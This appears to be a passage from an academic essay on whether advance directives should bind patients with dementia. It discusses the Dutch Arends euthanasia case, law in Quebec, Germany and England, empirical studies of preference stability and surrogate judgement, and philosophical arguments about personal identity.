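Dutch courts have had to decide how far a person's written wish can replace her present agreement. In 2016 the geriatrician Marinou Arends ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe Alzheimer's disease, whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel. Mrs Cornel's mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia. When Mrs Cornel received her own diagnosis in 2012, she wrote a statement asking for euthanasia if she could no longer live at home with her husband. In 2015 she changed it to ask for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right". She also signed a printed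 clause accepting that a doctor might act on her request even if she would have changed her mind had she been fully conscious.

In March 2016 Mrs Cornel moved into a nursing home against her will. She was usually anxious, angry or in despair, and at night she banged on doors looking for her husband. About twenty times a day she told staff that she wanted to die. But when Arends asked whether she should help her die, Mrs Cornel said this would be going too far. Arends asked three times and never got a yes. She consulted two independent doctors, the nursing staff and the family, who all agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably and that the conditions in her request were met. On the morning of the euthanasia, Arends slipped a sedative into Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her why. Mrs Cornel half rose during the final injections, and her son-in-law gently laid her back while Arends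 finished.

Buijsen's *Mutatis mutandis on euthanasia and advanced dementia in the Netherlands* counts five bodies that ruled on the case. Prosecutors charged Arends with ending a life on request and, alternatively, with murder. A court in The Hague acquitted her in 2019. It found that she had no duty to ask the patient to confirm her earlier request when the patient couldn't understand the question. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2020. *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2020) explains that prosecutors had appealed only to have the law clarified, so Arends faced no further consequences.

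According to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia*, a doctor may follow a written request from a patient with advanced dementia if all the usual conditions for euthanasia are met, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. What the patient does and says can still matter. *Dutch court approves euthanasia for people with dementia* (2020), published by Alliance VITA, a group that campaigns against euthanasia, quotes a passage about behaviour or remarks suggesting that the patient's condition doesn't match the one described in the request.

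Wijsbek and Nys defend the ruling. In their view, Mrs Cornel did not understand what euthanasia was and no longer recognised herself in a mirror, so her answer to Arends couldn't revoke her request. By the same reasoning, her daily remarks about wanting to die couldn't confirm it, though they were evidence of how much she was suffering. They criticise Dworkin for not distinguishing killing from letting die. A doctor violates a patient's autonomy by treating her against her refusal, but not by declining to kill her. A written request for euthanasia therefore permits a doctor to carry it out but never requires it.

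The difficulty is that people can usually take back permission very easily. A kidney donor can do so by saying no, without a good reason. Someone who thinks that even a confused no should be enough to stop a killing can accept everything Dworkin says about refusals of treatment, because stopping a lethal injection and forcing treatment on someone are different acts. The sedative in the coffee also made Mrs Cornel less likely to express such a refusal. Wijsbek and Nys admit that killing a conscious person who doesn't know what is about to happen "smacks of murder", and say that their intuition and their considered judgement conflict.

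The wording of the 2015 request is also a problem for their argument, because on a natural reading Mrs Cornel kept the final decision for herself. They explain that the Dutch medical association still required patients to confirm such requests at the time, and that her doctor had told her so. This accounts for the new phrase, but it doesn't show what she would have written under the later rules.

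The strongest part of their defence is that she was suffering, so her earlier wishes and her present interests favoured the same decision. The case therefore doesn't test how much authority a directive has over a contented patient. Dutch law would not have allowed euthanasia for Margo, whatever she had written, because she wasn't suffering unbearably.

### What cancels a directive in law

Éducaloi's *Medical aid in dying* reports that Quebec has allowed advance requests for assisted dying since 30 October 2024. People with a serious and incurable illness that will lead to incapacity, such as Alzheimer's, can make one. The person has to make the request while she can still consent to care, and describe the symptoms that should trigger the assisted death. L'Appui's *Advance request for medical aid in dying* adds that she can withdraw or change the request while she is legally competent.

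In 2021, Quebec introduced a separate procedure that let patients near death consent to medical aid in dying up to 90 days ahead, in case they lost capacity. The Government of Quebec's *Act respecting end-of-life care* requires staff to respect any refusal the patient expresses, so a patient too ill to consent can still stop the procedure. Such a rule would be harder to apply to advance requests, because people with dementia often push carers away when they are being washed or dressed, and someone would have to judge whether the same gesture towards a doctor with a syringe was a refusal to die.

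German lawyers call the wish of someone who can no longer decide freely her *natural will*. The German Civil Code lets people revoke an advance directive at any time and in any form, but doesn't specify whether they need capacity to do it. Most legal commentators think they do, while a minority would let clear signs of a will to live cancel an earlier refusal of treatment.

The Code protects the natural will more directly when a patient resists treatment. Treating her is then compulsion, which requires a court's approval and must fit what she decided, or would have decided, while she had capacity. Her resistance makes treatment harder to justify but does not rule it out. These safeguards apply to treating a patient who objects, whereas a patient like Ruth, who refused antibiotics in advance and now asks for them, needs protection from being left untreated. The unsettled question about revocation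 therefore matters more for her.

English law gives more weight to the patient's present wishes. She needs capacity to withdraw an advance refusal of treatment, but need not do so in writing. However, section 25(2)(c) of the Mental Capacity Act also makes the refusal invalid if she "has done anything else clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision. *Advance Decisions* (Ruck Keene, 2026), a barrister's guide to the law, sets out two readings of this provision. On the narrow reading, only what she did before losing capacity counts, and doctors might have to let her die while she begged for treatment. In *Re PW*, a 2021 case about a Jehovah's Witness, Mr Justice Poole took the wider view that what a patient does after losing capacity can also count, including what she says.

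This gives a patient who can't withdraw her refusal a way of defeating it, but Poole stressed that the inconsistency must be clear and that courts should not strain to find one. In the earlier case *Re QQ*, another judge thought a few fleeting remarks in favour of treatment would not have been enough. But Poole also said that fluctuating support for a refusal may well show that it is no longer the patient's fixed decision. Ruth forgets within minutes that she is ill. If she asked for treatment every time a doctor explained her condition, a court might treat her requests as either fleeting remarks or a settled wish.

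A patient can't avoid the rule by planning for it. In *A Local Authority v E*, a woman with severe anorexia had written that doctors should not treat behaviour "seemingly contrary" to her directive as a change of decision. The judge said he would have held this instruction invalid. Davis would regard the instruction as a resolution preference and the best guide to respecting her autonomy, but it isn't binding in England. People there also can't write a binding Ulysses contract for psychiatric treatment, because an advance decision can refuse treatment but not demand it.

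A directive may be found invalid before anyone has to ask whether the patient cancelled it. Kitzinger (2025) observed hearings about a 90-year-old woman with dementia who had signed a document refusing any treatment that required going into hospital. Her daughter said that she had signed it to make the visiting adviser leave, and that the neighbour named as witness was not in the room. When asked at the time what should happen if she had a stroke, the woman had told her daughter to do as she liked. In November 2025 the judge found the document invalid and decided that it should not be used even as evidence of her wishes. Kitzinger, who has made an advance refusal herself, wondered whether people who do mean their refusals can make sure that doctors follow them.

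Margo has said nothing about antibiotics since she signed her refusal, and her cheerfulness is hard to describe as clearly inconsistent with it. In England her doctors might rely on a different part of section 25, under which a refusal doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that she failed to anticipate something that would have affected her decision. If she had only ever pictured herself as miserable, her happiness might qualify. Ruck Keene warns that using this provision to bring in the later wishes of a patient who lacks capacity comes "perilously close" to replacing her autonomy with paternalism. The provision would not help Rupina's doctors, because she foresaw that she might be content. But she has told her carers that she is afraid of dying, and a court might treat that as clearly inconsistent with her refusal.

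## How well do people foresee what they will want, and how do others judge the conflict?

When Margo refused treatment, she was deciding about a life she had never experienced. Suppose she expected to be frightened and ashamed but turned out to be cheerful. How much her mistake matters depends on why her refusal has authority. If doctors should follow it because it is evidence of what is good for her, her mistake makes it poor evidence. The mistake matters much less if they should follow it because she was entitled to decide, just as a man's refusal of a job in Leeds still stands even if he was wrong to think he would be lonely there.

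Some mistakes undermine a decision. A patient who refuses an operation because she thinks the surgeon plans to amputate her leg, when he only wants to set it, hasn't decided about the operation on offer. Margo's refusal would be undermined in the same way if she had believed that dementia always meant constant pain. But if she broadly understood what the disease does and only misjudged how she would feel, a defender of her entitlement can say that capable people often misjudge such things and others still respect their choices.

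### A life that nobody can imagine in advance

The philosopher Emily Walsh thinks people who write directives about dementia face a deeper problem than misjudging their future moods. She begins with a real patient, Mrs Black, who was diagnosed with mid-stage dementia at eighty-five. Mrs Black could no longer remember her relatives' names or faces, but her nurses found her exceptionally happy. When she developed a dangerous bacterial infection, the people responsible for her care followed her advance directive, and she died as a result. In *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* (2020), Walsh argues against the view that this was the right decision, a view she attributes to Dworkin and McMahan, among others.

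Her argument relies on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a *transformative experience*. Such an experience teaches you something that you could not have learned without going through it, and it also changes what you care about. Becoming a parent is a common example. Applied to dementia, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Dementia radically changes a person's mental abilities, and with them what her days and her relationships are like for her.
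2. Someone who has never had dementia can't adequately imagine that life.
3. The change also alters some of the things that matter most to her.
4. Preferences that result from such a change are legitimate.
5. Doctors should therefore give weight to what she wants now, and have less confidence in her directive.

The fourth step is the most contentious, because many defenders of directives say that the disease, rather than the patient's own judgment, changed her wishes. Parenthood offers some support for Walsh. A woman who cares less about her career after having a child may not have reasoned her way to her new priorities, but people don't regard those priorities as a symptom of illness.

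Persad (2020), in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience*, points out that doctors could accept this conclusion and give Mrs Black's present preferences some weight, but still give her directive more. He also notes that Dworkin was writing about severe dementia. Patients in the middle stages can often say what they want, and Persad thinks even Dworkin could honour such a patient's request for pain relief over her earlier instructions.

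His more important reply is that people can reasonably reject a transformation they can't imagine. Paul herself held that the choice should depend on whether you value discovering what the new life is like, so someone who doesn't value that has good reason to avoid the transformation. The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that this gives no way to choose between transformations, since a woman may want to be transformed by motherhood but not by emigration or dementia. On either view, she can decide against dementia without knowing what it feels like.

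You would be entitled to refuse a pill that made you permanently content but unable to recognise your children, even though you can't know what life after the pill is like and would presumably be glad afterwards that you had taken it. If you refuse the pill, though, you keep the life you have. Persad acknowledges that people facing dementia don't have this option, because their only alternative to living with it is to die. By the time doctors act on the directive, there is also a contented patient who will lose her life. The pill example shows that someone who has never had dementia may still be entitled to decide about it, but a defender of the directive must also explain why that person's decision should prevail over what the contented patient has to lose.

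Persad doubts the second step as well. A few conditions that cause dementia are reversible, and people who have recovered could describe what it was like. Their reports would be useful, but they may not remember much because their memory was failing at the time, and they would be judging the experience with their old values restored.

He also warns that if doctors stopped honouring directives, a woman who dreads dementia might end her life while she still enjoys it, because she couldn't count on anyone to follow her instructions later. This is a reason to honour directives as a general practice, much as people's need to rely on wills is a reason to honour wills, but it doesn't show that Mrs Black herself was better off dead.

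### Do people keep the preferences they write down?

Even people without dementia may change what they want from one year to the next. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviews studies in which the same people stated their preferences for end-of-life care more than once. Of the 59 suitable articles, 24 gave enough data to calculate how many people or preferences had stayed the same, and in 17 of those, more than 70 per cent of preferences were stable. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it, and people who had planned their care in advance changed their preferences less than others. The studies' methods differed too much for the results to be combined into a single estimate.

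In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 more recent studies of 5,711 patients and reached a gloomier conclusion. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences.

The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed even once. If 15 per cent of patients, chosen at random each time, change their answer between one interview and the next, then 15 per cent will have changed at least once after two interviews, and about 62 per cent (1 − 0.85⁶) after seven, the most in any of the studies. The same patients would therefore seem stable in a study with two interviews but not in one with seven. Murali and colleagues found that the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for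 each additional assessment. Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues, in *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, followed 104 people who probably had six months or less to live. After a month, 81 per cent had the same preference, but 32 per cent changed at least once during the whole follow-up.

Some of these changes followed the patient's mood or circumstances. In one study that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to switch to wanting a better life over a longer one. In another, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to start wanting to die at home. If a patient would refuse treatment in a bad week and accept it in a better one, her refusal is weak evidence of what would be good for her. It can still be a valid decision, just as a vote is valid even if the voter wavered for months.

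Patients who can answer an interviewer's questions can usually also rewrite their directives, so their changes of mind are mainly a reason to review directives regularly. Margo's doctors, however, need to know how much weight to give a preference that she can no longer revise. The research also covers a fairly narrow group, since most studies involved white older adults living in the community in North America or Europe, according to *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*.

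### Six and a half minutes of film

*Advance directives for future dementia can be modified by a brief video* (Volhard, Jessen and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people's picture of dementia affects what they would refuse. The participants were 278 women aged 19 to 89 from the area around Bonn. Some imagined having advanced dementia, and the rest imagined being physically frail with a clear mind. Each woman then rated, from 0 to 4, how likely she was to want life-sustaining treatment in each of five emergencies. Those who imagined dementia were less willing to have treatment overall, particularly a feeding tube and antibiotics for pneumonia.

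The 185 women who had imagined dementia then watched one of two short films, which the researchers had cut from a documentary about one woman. One film showed what she could no longer do, while her relatives talked about the abilities she had lost. The other showed her doing things she could still manage. The women who saw the second film were more willing to have treatment, by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect. A randomly chosen woman from this group would give higher ratings than one from the other group roughly 62 per cent of the time. The films made a clear difference only for antibiotics and for surgery on an aneurysm, the two treatments most likely to restore the patient's physical health.

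The women in the experiment rated imaginary treatments, and none of them wrote or changed a directive, despite the paper's title. Nobody knows how long the effect lasted. No group watched a neutral film, so the comparison can't show whether the positive film made women more willing or the negative one made them less so.

The result is still a problem for anyone who would follow Margo's refusal on the grounds that it is evidence of what is good for her. She refused antibiotics for pneumonia, and the editing of a few minutes of film can apparently affect how people feel about that treatment. But the positive film was as selective as the negative one. Volhard and colleagues mention an earlier trial by Volandes and colleagues in which more people chose care aimed only at comfort after watching a woman with dementia who could not communicate, walk or feed herself. A fair film would have to show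 both kinds of patient, and a viewer still wouldn't know which kind she would become.

### How well do relatives guess?

Relatives can see how a patient is living now, but under substituted judgement they have to work out what she would have decided, and they are often wrong. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had already discussed her wishes with them.

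If the only answers were yes and no, tossing a coin would be right half the time, so the relatives' 68 per cent is a modest improvement. Some of their errors may arise because patients' own answers vary. If a patient would give the same answer only 80 per cent of the time, even someone who knew her perfectly would often seem to get her wishes wrong. Software that predicts preferences would have the same problem.

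How much this matters depends partly on what the patient wanted from her surrogate. In a 1992 study by Sehgal and colleagues, 39 per cent of dialysis patients said they would give a surrogate no leeway to override their directives, 19 per cent a little, 11 per cent a lot and 31 per cent complete leeway. A patient who gives complete leeway has handed over the decision. If her daughter has her treated because she seems happy, the daughter respects her mother's entitlement to decide, even if she is wrong about what her mother would have chosen. Anyone who writes a directive could easily say how much leeway she wants to give, and her doctors would then know how strictly she wants it followed.

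### Which changes make someone seem like a different person?

Relatives often say that a patient with dementia is no longer the person they knew. Dresser and others have argued that if this is literally true, the earlier self had no right to write instructions for the later one. That argument depends partly on how much people's personalities change. DeMarco and Lipuma, in *Dementia, Advance Directives, and Discontinuity of Personality* (2016), examined the studies in detail and found the evidence weak, mainly because the samples were small and the researchers meant different things by personality. They deny that changes in personality invalidate an advance directive.

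Whether a researcher finds a change in someone's personality can depend on how the trait is defined. Suppose a woman who used to talk all through dinner now sits quietly because she can't find her words. A researcher who measures sociability by how much someone talks will record a large change, while one who asks whether she still likes company may record none.

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) avoided this problem by asking relatives directly about the patient's identity. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory* reports that they recruited 248 people who had a family member with Alzheimer's, frontotemporal dementia or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Frontotemporal dementia can damage moral behaviour and make people dishonest, while ALS mainly affects movement. According to *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, damage to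 moral traits was the main reason a patient seemed to be someone else. Memory loss had no measurable effect, and frontotemporal dementia changed perceived identity the most.

The study relied on relatives' impressions, with no independent observation of the patients' moral behaviour. A wife who feels that her husband has become a stranger may judge his behaviour more harshly as a result, which would produce some of the same correlation. Strohminger and Nichols also found that perceived change in identity accounted for the whole effect of the disease on the relationship between patient and carer. That fits their explanation, but relatives might instead have seen more change because the relationship was going badly.

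If the finding is right, Margo's family would probably still recognise her, because although she has lost much of her memory, she is very pleasant to visitors. This would help explain why her visitors might find it hard to regard what she wants now as less truly hers than what she wanted before. It would not settle whether she is the same individual in the philosophical sense, since relatives can feel that a patient has become a stranger without believing that a new human being has taken the patient's place.

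### Deciding for oneself and for someone else

Experiments on the "true self", meaning who someone really is deep down, suggest that many people reason this way. In a 2023 study, Earp and colleagues described a patient with dementia whose present preferences conflicted with her earlier instructions. Most participants who thought she was still her true self wanted to follow her present preferences. Dresser argues almost the reverse, that the earlier instructions lose their authority if the patient has become someone else. The participants may have thought that if she is still herself, she is still entitled to change her mind.

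Everyone in that study was deciding for another person. In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues asked whether people judge their own future in the same way. They recruited 1,506 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 1,445, aged 18 to 51, who passed attention checks. Each participant considered a stranger called Robin, a close friend or themselves. They first read about a fatal but treatable illness that the person might develop after a severe loss of mental abilities. They then gave a treatment preference for themselves or their friend, or learned Robin's.

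After a thirty-second film of nature, which stood for the passing years, they read that the person had developed Alzheimer's disease and the other illness, and now wanted the opposite. If the person now wanted treatment, the story described them as generally happy. If they now refused it, they were generally depressed. The table gives the share of participants who would follow the later preference:

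| | Refused earlier, now wants treatment | Wanted treatment earlier, now refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 78% | 64% |
| Friend | 77% | 63% |
| Oneself | 59% | 54% |

Most people followed the later preference in every version, including the one about themselves, but they were noticeably more willing to do so for others. They were also more likely to think that others were still their true selves. When the earlier preference was to refuse treatment, 75 per cent thought this of the stranger and 51 per cent thought it of themselves.

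The design leaves some doubt about what the participants were responding to. Everyone in the stories who wanted treatment was also happy, so a participant who cared only about happiness would have given the same answers as one who cared about respecting present wishes. People who were deciding for themselves had chosen the earlier preference, whereas the researchers assigned Robin's at random, so some of the gap may only show that people stick to opinions they agree with. Nobody in the stories had put the earlier preference in writing, and a written record might have given it more authority.

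Toomey and colleagues suggest that people know their own reasons and values directly, and so notice more of what dementia would take away. They know much less about a stranger's reasons and values, and may assume that someone with dementia is the same person as before. If so, surrogates are systematically biased. A son who would want his own refusal followed may set aside his mother's because she sits enjoying her lunch and seems to him the same person she always was.

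The result doesn't show which perspective is more reliable. A visitor can see the patient, whom the writer of the directive had to imagine, but has to imagine the reasons that the writer knew firsthand. A majority opinion also couldn't settle who has authority. A capable Jehovah's Witness would still be entitled to refuse blood even if most people thought that doctors should give it to him against his will.

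These experiments should still worry philosophers, who often rely on their own reactions to cases. A reader may find it outrageous for doctors to ignore Margo's refusal if she imagines signing it, but also find it outrageous to let Margo die if she imagines sitting beside her while she paints. If her reaction depends on which scene she imagines, she needs an argument that doesn't rest on the reaction alone. The results give some support to Vogelstein's suspicion that wanting our own directives followed distorts our judgement, though only a minority of the participants insisted on their own earlier preference.

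### What doctors say they would do

Walsh thinks clinical practice already favours the present patient, and counts this against philosophers who would follow the directive. Persad replies that practice is often wrong. Some surgeons choose patients who are less likely to have complications, but nobody concludes that they should. Doctors might also distrust directives because they prefer to make decisions themselves.

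The evidence about practice is mixed. Volhard and colleagues cite a survey in which about a quarter of carers and health professionals would disregard an advance refusal of treatment, which suggests that most would not. Xu, Mehr and colleagues (2025), in *Advance care planning with people living with dementia*, interviewed 50 Dutch physicians, 47 American physicians and 3 American nurse practitioners. Three concerns recurred in both countries: respecting the patient's autonomy, basing decisions on careful thought and sound medicine, and sparing her suffering.

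These concerns can conflict when a decision is old. One Dutch doctor described a patient whose form still asked for hospital treatment, although the patient would no longer survive the ambulance ride. Dutch participants, especially the more experienced, thought doctors should be entitled to overrule decisions that no longer suited the situation. Americans more often said they would consult an ethics committee. An American emergency physician said that patients there are "presumed to want everything done until proven otherwise".

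Differences in law and fear of complaints may explain some of this, but the two groups also had different backgrounds. The Dutch participants had a median of 18 years' experience with dementia and mostly worked in nursing homes, whereas the Americans had a median of 4 years and mostly worked in hospitals. Many of them may also have volunteered because they were already interested in end-of-life care.

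The ambulance example is easier than Margo's case, because the patient who asked for hospital treatment presumably wanted it to help. A doctor who keeps him in bed can reasonably think he would have agreed. Margo refused antibiotics knowing they would probably work, so a doctor who gives them to her can't reasonably think the same unless he believes her refusal depended on expecting to be miserable.

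Nearly all the participants (46 of the 50 Dutch and 49 of the 50 Americans) said that the patient's wishes should count for more than the family's or the doctor's when planning future care. But a doctor who agreed could still either treat Margo or let her die, depending on whether he meant the wishes she had when she signed or the ones she has now.

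## Does a directive bind if the later patient is a different person?

Before she had dementia, Rupina signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment. She is now mostly content and is afraid of dying. If the woman who signed the directive no longer exists and a different person now lives in her body, doctors who follow it would be letting one person die because another asked them to.

Dresser argued in 1986 that dementia can have this effect. Her argument has five steps:

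1. A later patient is the same person as an earlier one only if enough psychological continuity links them.
2. Severe dementia can destroy so much of someone's memory and character that too little continuity remains.
3. The patient is then a different person from the one who signed the directive.
4. One person has no special authority to decide another's fate.
5. The directive therefore has no authority over the patient.

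In *Authority without identity*, Persad (2018) quotes Dresser, who sees "no particular reason" why the earlier person should decide rather than anyone else. According to Buford (2014), in *Descendants and Advance Directives*, DeGrazia called this the "someone-else problem" and Buchanan called it the "slavery argument". Buchanan's term reflects his view that controlling another person's life through a directive would resemble enslaving her.

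Dresser's argument concerns numerical identity, which means being the same individual, however much changed. It depends on the later patient literally being a different person, which relatives seldom mean when they call a patient a stranger.

### What continuity requires

Dresser took her account of identity from Parfit, who started with direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief, a desire or a character trait. *Connectedness* depends on how many of these connections hold between a person at one time and at another. Parfit called it strong if a person has at least half as many connections from one day to the next as nearly everyone has. *Continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

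Gligorov and Vitrano (2011), in *The Impact of Personal Identity on Advance Directives*, illustrate the difference with an example. At eighteen, Jenny remembers being twelve and still has many of the same goals. At thirty-five, she remembers being eighteen but hardly remembers being twelve, and her goals have changed. She now has few direct connections to her twelve-year-old self, but a chain of connections through the intervening years still links them. On Parfit's account, she is the same person throughout.

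Parfit also denied that there is always an answer to whether someone will survive. If half of a patient's memories and traits have gone, it may be neither true nor false that she is the person who signed the directive, even if we know everything about her brain and mind. Dresser's argument would then apply clearly only to patients who have lost much more than that.

### Does dementia break the chain?

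DeGrazia replied that a patient who can't remember her earlier life would still "probably have many overlapping chains of memory" linking her to it. In June, Rupina may remember some of May, and in May she remembered some of April. She has also kept most of her habits and tastes from each month to the next, and Parfit counted these as connections along with memories. A gradual disease can therefore remove every direct connection between a patient and the woman who signed the directive without breaking the chain.

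The chain may still break at a late stage. Limbaugh (2016), in *Animals, Advance Directives, and Prudence*, points out that someone with severe dementia may remember nothing from earlier in the day. On a memory-based psychological account of identity, she might not even be the individual who sat in her chair a few hours before.

If the standard of continuity is so strict that the patient will not survive the afternoon as the same person, the case for treating her would also be weaker, because antibiotics can't give her another year of life. They can only keep her body alive for a series of other people, none of whom exists yet. Dresser needs a standard strict enough to separate the patient from the woman who signed the directive, but loose enough that the patient will still be the same person when the pneumonia clears. A sudden stroke fits this better than Alzheimer's disease does, because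 it might cause a single sharp break followed by years of stable character.

Buchanan and Dan Brock accepted a psychological account of personal identity for the sake of argument but proposed that a low degree of continuity is enough to remain the same person. They thought there would then be "very few if any real-world cases" in which brain damage destroyed one person and left a different one alive. A high threshold would have the strange result that new people would "spring full-blown into the world", with no parents, spouses, savings or debts. Pattinson, in *Advance Refusals and the Personal Identity Objection*, adds that someone who lost her memories and personality to a mental illness and later regained them would have died and come back to life.

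A supporter of Dresser could accept these results as inconvenient and answer that we may have good practical reasons to let Rupina keep the signer's savings even though she is someone else. That supporter would then have to explain why the same reasons don't support following the directive.

Readers disagree about what a low threshold implies for Margo. Gligorov and Vitrano think Buchanan and Brock must count her as the same person who signed the directive. Pattinson reads Buchanan as treating a patient much like her as a new person, over whom the directive has no authority. The low threshold seems to favour Gligorov and Vitrano's reading, since Margo talks, reads and paints, and presumably has much the same character from one day to the next.

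DeGrazia also denies that identity requires any psychological continuity. On the biological view he defends, each of us is a human animal and survives as long as that animal is alive. Being a person, in the sense of having certain mental abilities, is a phase the animal can enter and leave, just as it can become a student and stop being one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, DeGrazia used this point against the idea that a patient who is no longer a person at all can't be the same individual as before. That idea assumes that we are essentially persons.

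McMahan thinks we are embodied minds and that we survive as long as enough of the brain can still produce consciousness. He uses time-relative interests to discount a patient's later years, but he writes that "there are no cases in which progressive dementia results in a different individual". He adds that what remains may be only a fragment of the individual, who is gradually fading from existence.

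According to White (2020), in *Personal Identity and Self-Regarding Choice in Medical Ethics*, Sabine Müller, Merlin Bittlinger and Henrik Walter adopt a bodily account of identity because it guarantees that the signer and the patient are the same person. White objects that this assumes what they need to prove. If people have a right to decide for themselves, we must know that the patient is the signer before we can apply that right, so we can't choose a theory of identity to make it apply. Eric Olson, a leading defender of the view that we are animals, doesn't think this view has ethical consequences of this kind.

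### How sure must a doctor be?

Limbaugh argues that *animalists*, who think we are animals, should not be confident enough in their view to let a cheerful patient die because of it. He imagines a cheerful patient called Quinn, who has dementia and pneumonia and has refused treatment in advance. Because of a mix-up in the records, her doctor is only 75 per cent sure that she is in bed 347. The patient in bed 348 is just as cheerful and just as ill, but has not refused treatment. Hardly anyone would let the patient in bed 347 die on those odds. Limbaugh thinks a doctor should be equally reluctant when only 75 per cent sure that the patient is the same individual who signed the directive.

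Limbaugh's reason for doubt comes from a standard argument for animalism. A human animal is sitting in your chair and thinking, and you are the thing in the chair that is thinking, so you are that animal. A critic can replace "animal" with "brain" and conclude that you are a brain. Prominent animalists have replied that brains, tables and chairs don't exist, because the only things that exist are living organisms and the tiny particles that make everything up. But the main reason to believe in animals was common sense, which supports belief in tables just as strongly. Limbaugh concludes that an animalist who gives up tables should be less sure of animals too. The likely alternatives to animalism don't help the case for following the directive, since a psychological account may say that the signer no longer exists, and McMahan's may say that only a fragment of her remains.

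This argument depends on the doctor's uncertainty, so it doesn't show that a doctor who was certain of the patient's identity would be wrong to follow the directive. Limbaugh also leaves open how confident the doctor must be. Suppose that wrongly letting a patient die is *k* times as bad as wrongly treating one who had refused, and that *p* is the probability that the patient is the signer. Following the directive is the smaller risk only if *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). The doctor must therefore be more than 75 per cent sure if the fatal mistake is three times as bad, and more than 90 per cent sure if it is nine times as bad.

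Most people identify a patient without relying on animalism. A daughter visiting her mother may be more certain that this is her mother than of any philosophical theory, and she doesn't have to deny that tables exist. Limbaugh could answer that her certainty comes from ordinary cases and that severe dementia isn't one. But he also assumes that a directive can bind only the person who signed it, which several philosophers have denied.

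### Property in a successor

Buchanan and Brock thought that if someone ceases to exist and leaves behind a living being who is not a person, she keeps "something like a property right" to decide what happens to it. We let people give instructions about their corpses, and they extended this to a successor who has lost the capacities of a person. They did not extend it to a successor who is a person, because that would violate the successor's rights.

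Combined with a high threshold for identity, this would have an odd result. A woman's directive would bind her in the early stages of dementia, lose its authority when she became a new person, and regain it when that person's mind deteriorated far enough. Buchanan and Brock largely avoid this because their threshold is low, so there is almost no stage when the patient is both a person and someone new.

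Their comparison with a corpse works best for a patient who is permanently unconscious. Nothing doctors do can frighten or please her, so nobody loses anything if they follow the signer's wishes about her body. Dresser might well agree that they should stop treatment, but on the grounds that it does the patient no good.

Rupina is content and afraid of dying. Even if she had lost the capacities that make someone a person, a property right would not obviously permit her death. People own dogs, but an owner who let a cheerful dog die of a curable infection because of a plan he made years ago would wrong the dog. The Stanford entry calls extending such rights to conscious successors controversial and says it needs further defence. White reports that Buchanan and Brock themselves accepted that the signer's surviving interests may have to be weighed against the patient's present experiences. If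 so, the signer's instructions don't settle what happens to the patient the way an owner's instructions normally settle what happens to a house.

### Rights over the body one used to have

Persad grants Dresser, for the sake of argument, that dementia ends one person and begins another. He argues that the earlier person still has more say than a stranger, because she was the first person to live in that body and lived in it for a long time. He calls this *historical embodiment* and argues that it gives her rights over the body that can outlast her.

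People's rights over their bodies don't depend on what they can currently feel or use. A woman whose leg goes numb after a stroke still has a right to it, and a living donor can say which of her relatives should get the kidney that surgeons have just removed. Anyone who thinks the dead can refuse to donate organs already accepts that such rights can continue after death. Persad admits his argument won't persuade people who reject posthumous rights altogether.

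Persad adapts a story by the philosopher John Perry to ask what happens when someone else occupies the body. A streetcar runs over Julia and ruins her body, a stroke destroys Mary Frances's brain, and a doctor puts Julia's brain into Mary Frances's body. Persad supposes that Mary Frances had refused in writing to let anyone use her body for a transplant. He thinks she still has some claim over it, even though Julia now lives in it. At the least, someone might owe compensation for using her body, which no one would owe to a stranger. That would be enough to answer Dresser's remark that there is no particular reason to consult the earlier person.

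But suppose Julia catches pneumonia, and Mary Frances's husband shows the doctors the refusal and asks them to withhold antibiotics. Almost everyone would treat Julia. They might think the hospital owes the family an apology and a lot of money, but not that it should let Julia die. Rupina is in a similar position, except that nobody broke any rules to put her there.

Persad therefore needs another argument for directives that lead to death, and looks for one in the ethics of abortion. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a right to life does not include a right to use someone else's body, even to survive. Frances Kamm imagined "Buds", new people who come into existence inside young people's bodies and take them over, killing the original occupants. She thought an occupant could refuse to give up his body because he had it first, even if the Bud could already move it and feel pain through it.

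Persad then considers a brain-dead pregnant woman who refused life support in advance. Doctors could keep her body going until the birth, but he thinks they should follow her refusal, although the fetus will die. So the first occupant's right can override the claim of a rival who feels and controls the body, as in Kamm's example, and it can also outlast the first occupant's death. Persad concludes that it can prevail over such a rival even after the first occupant has died, which is the situation in dementia if Dresser is right about identity.

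That last step is open to doubt, because a claim may survive either of two differences alone and still fail when both are present. Kamm's occupant is alive and defending his own future, and the fetus in the brain-dead woman's case has never wanted anything. Rupina's case differs from both, since she wants to live and the woman who signed has no future to defend. Persad concedes that the two differences together might weaken the signer's claim more than each does alone. He replies that other differences strengthen it, because people rarely cause their own dementia, it can last much longer than a pregnancy, and a patient with dementia lacks a fetus's potential to become a person. The point about potential doesn't help if Rupina is already a person.

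Persad acknowledges that people may also object to keeping the pregnant woman's body alive for reasons other than historical embodiment, such as sex equality, but thinks that historical embodiment explains a wide range of reactions that would otherwise seem unconnected.

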